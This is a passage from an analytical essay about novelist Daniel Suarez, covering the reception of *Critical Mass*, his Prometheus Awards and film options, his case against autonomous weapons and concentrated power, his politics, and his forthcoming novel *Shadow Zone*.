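*Critical Mass* (2023) begins after the mission has gone wrong. Three of the miners have returned to Earth, but two colleagues are still at Ryugu, and the next chance to reach them is in four years, when the asteroid passes near Earth again. No government will help, and China, Russia and the United States each want to get the material the crew mined and keep it from the others. The three survivors have themselves smuggled back into space to build a rescue ship there.

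Most of the plot follows from what the ship requires. The builders need somewhere to live, so they construct a station that spins to simulate gravity. They need more material than they can afford to launch from Earth, so they set up a mass driver on the Moon, an electromagnetic track that throws cargo into space without a rocket. A refinery processes the ore, and a satellite that collects sunlight provides power. They pay for all this partly with a currency that no government on Earth controls.

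In the later novels, Suarez's consulting background is easiest to recognize in how he organized the orbital mechanics and space medicine. Both subjects were new to him, but he approached them as a consultant connecting a company's systems would, by working out which parts depend on which, what has to come first and who will pay for it.

Publishers Weekly called *Critical Mass* "dragging and excessively technical" and "more like a textbook than a thriller", in a review that Apple Books reprints on the novel's page. Kirkus Reviews liked the basic story but found the novel "ambitious but plodding". The reviewer complained that so little happens that repairing the station's plumbing becomes an important plot point. SFcrowsnest's *Critical Mass by Daniel Suarez* says, "I did not enjoy this book."

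Other critics enjoyed the same detail. New York Journal of Books' *Critical Mass* review described the novel as "hard science fiction at its best", meaning fiction that tries to respect known science. Library Journal's *Critical Mass* review compared it to the work of Kim Stanley Robinson, who is known for long, carefully researched novels about settling other planets. On the Apple Books page, a reader who says he used to work in astrodynamics praises Suarez for his accuracy. James Logan, a former chief of flight medicine at NASA, had praised the "scientific and operational literacy" of *Delta-v* in an endorsement on Suarez's website. An endorsement and an anonymous customer review are weak evidence, but both men claim expertise in the fields that Suarez had to learn from scratch.

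The negative reviews probably don't come from a dislike of technical fiction, since Publishers Weekly had called *Change Agent* outstanding six years earlier and Kirkus had praised the detail in *Delta-v*. Literary agents had made much the same complaint about *Daemon*. But *Daemon* has a murder in its opening pages and a villain who keeps setting traps, while *Critical Mass* depends on readers being interested in construction for its own sake.

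Suarez said in his speech that he "didn't shy away" from technical detail because he wanted to inspire future engineers and investors as well as entertain. He says students have written to tell him that they chose space-related degrees because of the two books. Some resemblance to a textbook may even help the books inspire such readers.

### The Prometheus Awards

Suarez gave that speech when he received his second Prometheus Award for Best Novel. The Libertarian Futurist Society, a volunteer organization of science fiction fans, gives the awards and first chose him in 2015, for *Influx*. Grossberg (2024) explains in *Suarez and Pratchett* that the society looks for good fiction that dramatizes the conflict between liberty and power and favors voluntary cooperation over coercion. Michael Grossberg, a co-founder of the society, chairs the committee that selects the finalists.

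The way both novels portray government helps explain their appeal to the voters. The villain of *Influx* is a secret government agency, and in *Critical Mass* private engineers succeed despite governments. Grossberg particularly commends the private currency in *Critical Mass*. He also calls the novel "fast-paced", a description Kirkus would have disputed.

The award is an honor, but a narrow one. According to Locus' *2024 Prometheus Awards Winners* (2024), all members of the society could vote, and two of the four other finalists were self-published novels. The win is better evidence that libertarian readers liked the theme of *Critical Mass* than that the book answers its critics. Suarez praised the society for not requiring him to belong to any political group.

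### Film options and the third space novel

Suarez told Kuhr in 2015 that studios had optioned all but one of his books. None has yet reached the screen, and *Influx* has come closest. 20th Century Fox acquired the rights shortly before the novel was published in 2014, according to Reactor, a science fiction magazine. Suarez met the studio's screenwriters and was optimistic, but Fox never made the film.

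Sony Pictures took over the film adaptation of *Influx* in April 2020. Deadline's *Sony Acquires Sci-Fi Thriller Novel Influx* (2020) reported that David S.F. Wilson would direct and that Zak Olkewicz was writing the script. Shanfeld's *Will Smith to Star in Sci-Fi Thriller ‘Resistor’ From Sony Pictures* (2024) reported that Smith had agreed to star in the film, now titled *Resistor*, that a second writer, Eric Singer, had produced another draft, and that the film needed a director again. By 2025, Sony had a finished script but was still looking for a director, according to an email from Suarez to his readers quoted in the Libertarian Futurist Society's *Author’s update* (2025). Swann's *Will Smith’s First Day On His New Movie Involved A BTS Fail* (2026) reported that Smith started shooting a different film, *Supermax*, in August 2026.

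The great movie that Robertson expected from *Change Agent* hasn't appeared either. Author Wars' *Change Agent* page, which draws on copyright records, shows that Netflix optioned the novel in February 2017 and again that August. It is unclear what Netflix did with it afterwards. In his 2025 email, Suarez said an independent television adaptation of another of his novels had recently ended after several years of development, but he didn't name the novel.

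Suarez said the time he spent on the two adaptations had delayed his books. That partly explains why his one-year timetable no longer matches his output. *Influx* came out 19 months after *Kill Decision*, but *Critical Mass* came out 45 months after *Delta-v*.

The other reason is research. Suarez still plans to complete the *Delta-v* trilogy, but he wrote in 2025 that the research for the third novel had been "significant" and that he wanted to take the time to do it right. He postponed that book in favor of a stand-alone thriller on a subject he had already researched. He was due to deliver the thriller's manuscript to Dutton in 2025, and his next novel, *Shadow Zone*, is now due out on 30 March 2027. He has not announced a date for the third *Delta-v* novel.

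## What he argues about autonomous weapons and concentrated power

Suarez got the idea for *Kill Decision* (2012) from a hobby drone. He told the *Spectator* journalist Mary Wakefield, in *Drone warfare is coming* (2012), that a small quadcopter swerving around obstacles had reminded him of a bee pollinating flowers, and he thought such a machine could slip into places that are normally out of bounds. He began reading about drones and came across "lethal autonomy", a machine's ability to choose and kill a target without a person's approval. He told Kuhr that he interviewed special forces operatives and robotics experts for the book, and read dozens of books about robots, social insects and swarms.

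In *Kill Decision*, drones assassinate people in the United States, and because no pilot controls them, it is very hard to find out who sent them. Daniel Suarez's website calls this a new era of "cheap, anonymous war". According to his page on the book, the heroine, Linda McKinney, studies African weaver ants, and the people behind the attacks have stolen her software model of how a colony behaves. Weaver ants have no commander. An ant that meets an intruder releases chemicals, nearby ants attack and release more, and the colony gathers its forces. Like the Daemon, a swarm of drones that follow similar rules does its damage without understanding anything. The drones need no radio link to a headquarters, and losing a few of them hardly matters.

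Alexander Rose, who has designed combat robots, called the technology "accurate and chilling" in an endorsement on the same page. He was also the director of the Long Now Foundation, which had hosted Suarez's talk on bots, so he was not impartial.

### What pushes the decision onto machines

Suarez made the argument outside his fiction in June 2013, in a TEDGlobal talk in Edinburgh, *The kill decision shouldn't belong to a robot* (2013). In Amara's transcript, he begins with two automatic sniper stations on the border between North and South Korea. Both could identify a person and open fire, one of them at more than a kilometer. A person still had to approve each shot, but Suarez pointed out that this was a choice and not a technical requirement. He expected that too much video for people to review, radio jamming and the wish for deniability would lead to weapons that fire without human approval.

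Drones film more than people can watch. Suarez said the American fleet produced 71 hours of video in 2004 and 300,000 in 2011, and that new systems would put up to 65 cameras on one aircraft. Software then has to pick out what deserves attention, so people end up looking at what the software selects. The 2004 figure is suspicious. A year earlier, in an interview with Frank Rieger for the German newspaper FAZ (2012), Suarez had given the same numbers as hours of flight. A single Predator can stay in the air for about a day, so 71 hours would be only three or four long flights in a year when the United States was fighting two wars. His argument depends only on the rapid growth, which is real.

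Jamming matters because a remotely piloted drone depends on its radio link. An enemy can block the link or feed the drone false GPS positions, which both Suarez and Iran said had happened to an American RQ-170 over Iran in 2011, though American officials blamed a malfunction. A drone that picks its own targets can ignore radio signals. The war in Ukraine has partly proved Suarez right, since heavy jamming led both sides to develop drones that can home in on a target after losing contact. But both sides also fly drones that trail a fiber-optic cable, which radio jamming doesn't affect, so an army can resist jamming and still keep a person in control.

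Suarez considered deniability the most powerful pressure. If factories around the world copy a successful drone using ordinary electronic parts, investigators will learn little from the wreckage about who launched it. A country that can't identify its attacker can't retaliate, so small states, companies, criminal gangs and rich individuals might risk an attack. In some cases, investigators have learned more than he feared. When drones and missiles hit Saudi oil plants in September 2019, Yemen's Houthi movement claimed responsibility, but the debris pointed to Iranian designs. Iran denied involvement. Identifying the manufacturer still left doubt about who had fired the weapons, which may be enough to prevent retaliation.

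### Why he thinks democracy is at risk

Suarez worries more about a few leaders being able to fight without anyone's help than about drones killing the wrong people. Around 1400, he said in the talk, the few who could afford castles and armored knights dominated everyone else. Gunpowder made both obsolete. Armies grew, and rulers who depended on large numbers of ordinary people began to share power with them. Autonomous weapons would end that dependence and could reverse what he called a five-century trend toward democracy.

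This history is oversimplified. Cannon were expensive too and helped kings subdue their nobles, so for a long time gunpowder strengthened absolute monarchs at least as much as parliaments. Mass armies later served Napoleon and Stalin. But Suarez's argument requires only that rulers have to bargain with people whose cooperation they need, and there is better evidence for that. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918, after relying on both to fight the First World War. Soldiers can also refuse orders. The coup in Moscow in August 1991 failed partly because troops would not storm the parliament building, whereas robots would have followed orders to do so. Suarez told Wakefield that war should require "buy-in from other human beings who choose to follow".

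He also thinks people in high-tech countries are the most exposed, because their phones, payments and social media leave a record of whom they know. Software can turn these records into a map of a social group, with the organizers and opinion-makers at its hubs. Marketers use such maps to choose who gets free samples, but a repressive government could use them to find and kill those people before their ideas spread.

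### The treaty and the safeguards

In the talk, Suarez called for an international treaty banning the development and deployment of killer robots. He cited as a model a November 2012 US Department of Defense directive, which he said required a human in all lethal decisions and so temporarily banned autonomous weapons in the American military.

That overstates the directive. Robillard's *The ‘Killer Robots’ Are Us* quotes its definition of an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The directive did not forbid such weapons, but it required that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and it let senior officials approve new systems. The department kept this approach when it revised the directive in 2023.

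Suarez told FAZ that he expected political leaders to sign a treaty on robotic weapons, since they would be prime targets themselves, but feared that they would agree to spare only one another. So he wanted the treaty to restrict the use of these weapons against individual citizens, who can't afford elaborate defenses.

A TEDGlobal attendee from the design firm Made by Many reported that Suarez gave humanity ten years, until 2023, before it would be too late. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions require consensus. Their group of experts was due to report to a review conference in November 2026, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding treaty by the end of that year. Mofibo's undated podcast description, *Can the UN Ban AI Powered Killer Robots Before It's Too Late*,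 says that delegates are still discussing a treaty and that no meaningful international rules exist. Even a strong agreement in Geneva might not address what Suarez fears most, because the convention covers armed conflict and not how a government polices its own people.

Suarez wants to keep civilian drones, which he considers useful for work such as search and rescue, and he proposes transparency as the safeguard. Each robot would leave the factory with a cryptographically signed ID, a number that anyone can check but nobody can easily forge. An app would show people which drones and driverless vehicles were nearby and where they had been. He suggested to FAZ that drones also have colors, such as green for local government, blue for national government and red for private owners. Sensors and unarmed civic drones would look for machines without a valid ID and alert people. In high-security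 areas, the civic drones might snare such a machine and drag it to a bomb disposal facility.

Criminals would leave out the ID, but a drone without one would then stand out. The United States later adopted part of the idea, and since 2023 federal rules have required most drones to broadcast an identifying number and their position, although the public can't use the number to look up the owner. Suarez's version goes further by making every driverless car's past movements public, which would also expose where its passengers had been. He doesn't address this problem in the talk, though he objects strongly to that kind of tracking elsewhere.

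His position on defense is also unsettled. He told Wakefield that countries would need drones that autonomously destroy other drones, and he told FAZ that law-abiding states must have the best drones available. By the time of the TED talk, he preferred to alert people rather than send up killer drones in response. Allowing defensive drones would complicate a ban, because drones built to destroy other drones use much of the same technology as those built to kill people, and inspectors would have trouble telling them apart.

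### Would machines obey the laws of war better?

The laws of war require soldiers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has long argued that machines might eventually do this better than people. A frightened soldier who can't tell whether an approaching man is armed may shoot first, but a robot can wait, since nobody dies if the man destroys it. A robot also doesn't get tired or want revenge.

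When the Carnegie Council hosted Paul Scharre to discuss his book *Army of None* (2018), the host asked whether future enemies would "feel no pity, no remorse, and no fear". Arkin argues that the lack of fear is an advantage. On Slashdot's *'Don't Fear the Robopocalypse'*, a commenter asked whether readers would rather have a carefully tested robot come to their village or a squad of soldiers who hadn't slept in two days and had just evacuated a comrade whose leg was blown off, and another reader asked for neither.

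Wakefield asked Suarez whether "kill decision" drones would mean fewer deaths in war or more. "At best it's a wash", he said. He accepted that precise weapons can kill far fewer people, but argued that the dead might be the people who would have overthrown a repressive regime. Such a small number of deaths might not cause an international outcry, and millions could be left living under that regime. He also warned that in an all-out war between major powers, precision weapons could kill on an industrial scale.

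He also told FAZ that countries that care about human rights would be careful with automated killing, while rogue states and criminals would not mind if their drones made mistakes. Nobody could charge a drone's firmware with war crimes in The Hague, he said, and it would be unclear whether to blame the manufacturer, the buyer or the operators.

These answers don't refute Arkin. If robots spared civilians whom exhausted soldiers would have killed, those civilians would die under a ban, and Suarez's position implies that protecting democracy is worth their deaths. But Arkin's argument doesn't refute Suarez either, because a machine might follow every rule about civilians in wartime and still give its owner an army that never refuses to fight. The owner could also change the software that makes the machine follow those rules.

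### His campaign ties

In May 2015, Suarez told Kuhr that he supported the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts who want limits on military robots. He had asked FAZ's readers to support it in 2012. He also told Kuhr that he supported the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which he associated with Human Rights Watch, and that he was on the executive board of Responsible Robotics, now called the Foundation for Responsible Robotics.

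Mines Action Canada, a disarmament group, recommended his TED talk and described him as a supporter of the campaign but not a member. The campaign publicized his FAZ interview in a short notice, *Swarming Killing Machines*.

There is little sign that these ties are still active. Suarez's links page lists him as a Responsible Robotics board member, but the newest novel on the page is *Change Agent*, so the entry probably dates from before 2019. The current biography on his website mentions none of the three organizations. *Author Events*, his list of appearances from 2014 to October 2023, includes several space conferences but no arms-control campaign event. He may have left the board or stopped mentioning it.

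### Does efficiency weaken democracy?

Suarez's case against autonomous weapons extends an argument he had made to Time before *Freedom™* came out. He said people are building modern civilization into a "precision machine", in which media, transportation, food and information systems all have single points of failure, parts whose breakdown stops the whole system. Efficient systems also need fewer people to run them, which he thinks undermines democracy.

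In his 2013 essay *Why drones make us nervous*, which followed the TED talk, he applied this to narrow AI. He considered drones only the most visible part of an automation revolution in which software already managed stock trading, banking and power grids. One of his examples was a botnet, in which one or two people control perhaps a million hijacked computers.

He is right about fragility. In July 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, not an attack, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. Many organizations had installed the same product, the kind of monoculture Suarez had worried about as a consultant.

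His claim about democracy is weaker as he stated it. Most Americans worked on farms in 1800, and fewer than 2% do now, yet a much larger share of Americans can vote today. Farms needed fewer workers, but other employers needed them, and governments needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. The danger to democracy arises when those in power need very few people for any purpose.

Oil states come closest to that situation, because a government can fund itself from oil revenue without taxing or employing most of its people. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-rich countries tend to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011 after tracking countries over long periods. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is one, so strong institutions can apparently survive when a government doesn't depend on its taxpayers. Suarez's warning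 is therefore most convincing for countries where institutions are already weak.

His remedy is regional self-reliance. He complained to Time that Americans get their trash cans from 8,000 miles away. He wanted each region to be able to supply more of its own needs in its own way, so that one failure would not spread everywhere, but he wasn't calling for survivalism or for everyone to farm. He later told Kuhr that people should build local mesh networks, in which devices pass messages directly to one another, because this would make mass surveillance impractical.

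Suarez is right to want spare capacity, but it doesn't have to be local. In 2022, the shutdown of one baby formula factory in Michigan worsened a shortage across the United States, the kind of failure he describes. The government relieved the shortage partly by flying in formula from Europe. People are safest with several independent suppliers, some of them far away, because a flood or drought can hit a whole region at once.

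Cost is another difficulty. Suarez wrote in his 2013 essay that societies that reject automation will be at a competitive disadvantage. A region that pays more to make its own trash cans faces a similar disadvantage, and he doesn't explain to Time why voters or companies would accept it. They might accept it for food or electricity, where failure is dangerous, but probably not for everything.

Local control can also be undemocratic. Suarez told Time that people who don't have to answer to a distant power can make their own decisions. But in much of the American South, state and local officials kept most Black citizens from voting for generations, until the federal government intervened in the 1960s. Suarez would probably concede this, since he told Publishers Weekly that he opposes unaccountable power even in "the local bowling league". Even so, his self-reliant regions would still need someone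 outside to check them.

### Is he a libertarian?

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction finds a strong libertarian philosophy in *Delta-v* and *Critical Mass*, and Suarez's two Prometheus Awards also suggest a libertarian reading. That reading describes the plots fairly but only partly fits his stated opinions.

He supports regulation if it is done openly. When Publishers Weekly asked whether a benign version of the secret bureau in *Influx* might be useful, he said no, but added that society rightly requires driver's licenses and restricts access to radioactive materials. In his 2013 CNN opinion piece *Drones over U.S.?*, he judged the Federal Aviation Administration's plan for civilian drones sound. He told Kuhr that social media companies decide unilaterally what to do with their users' data and that society needs checks and balances on these networks.

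Suarez told Time that he was "against unanswerable concentrations of power" in government, private industry or religion. He is not against business, and reminded the magazine that he had his own corporation. He told Kuhr that private contractors carried out 70% of the functions of the National Security Agency, the American electronic spying agency, and questioned how accountable those companies were. When he accepted his second Prometheus Award in 2024, he named "monolithic corporations" alongside dictatorial governments and intolerant social movements as threats to free imagination. He told an audience of libertarians that he wanted to preserve democratic institutions as people settled space, and to stop despotic individuals as well as governments from dominating it.

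Suarez and the libertarians both dislike secrecy and surveillance, and both favor decentralized systems. They differ over what makes power legitimate. Suarez thinks it has to be accountable to someone, and a private owner can be as unaccountable as a state. The same standard applies to the independent currency in *Critical Mass*, since escaping government control doesn't by itself make the people who run a currency accountable.

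### From a care robot to *Shadow Zone*

Suarez's recent short stories are closer to everyday life. In *Heir Apparent* (2025), set when Millennials are old, an AI-powered robot named Sonny is a popular nurse's aide at a nursing home. A resident leaves Sonny her entire estate, her distant relations contest the will, and the trial becomes a media circus. According to the Libertarian Futurist Society, Suarez sees the story as a test of where the legal and ethical lines fall for intelligent machines. A robot can't own property under present law, so such a bequest raises the question of who would really control the money.

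*All the Childhood You Can Afford* is a satire about a future in which only the very rich can afford to have children while they are alive. Other people arrange to become parents after their deaths, once their investments have grown enough to pay for a childhood. Suarez issued the story in 2025, but it had already appeared in the anthology *Twelve Tomorrows* in 2015, so it is better evidence of what worried him then than of any recent change in his views.

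The newest public evidence of his views is an online conversation with the technology broadcaster Leo Laporte, dated 12 November 2026. According to TWiT's summary, they discussed autonomous weapons, the risks of concentrating power in a few centralized technologies, and why Suarez thinks resilience and optimism matter. They also discussed local AI models, which run on a user's own computer instead of in a company's data center. He covered much the same topics in interviews a decade earlier, although AI has changed a great deal since then.

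Autonomous weapons also appear in *Shadow Zone*, his forthcoming novel. In the publisher's description, the world is close to nuclear war when a viral post claims that a remote valley in New Hampshire will be safe from fallout. Millions of people head there. A technology billionaire has already built a luxury bunker in the valley, and he and his followers believe that civilization deserves its downfall and that only they are fit to run the world afterwards. An all-seeing AI and autonomous weapons protect them while they try to drive the refugees out. Michael Ryan, a New York paramedic brought to the valley against his will, leads hackers, engineers and citizen soldiers against them.

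The premise combines the powerful individuals Suarez warned about at TEDGlobal with the survivalism he rejected in the Time interview. It also has a real counterpart. In 2018, the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff described meeting five very wealthy men preparing for a catastrophe. One had nearly finished a bunker and wanted to know how to keep control of his guards once money was worthless. The men considered several solutions, including replacing the guards with robots.
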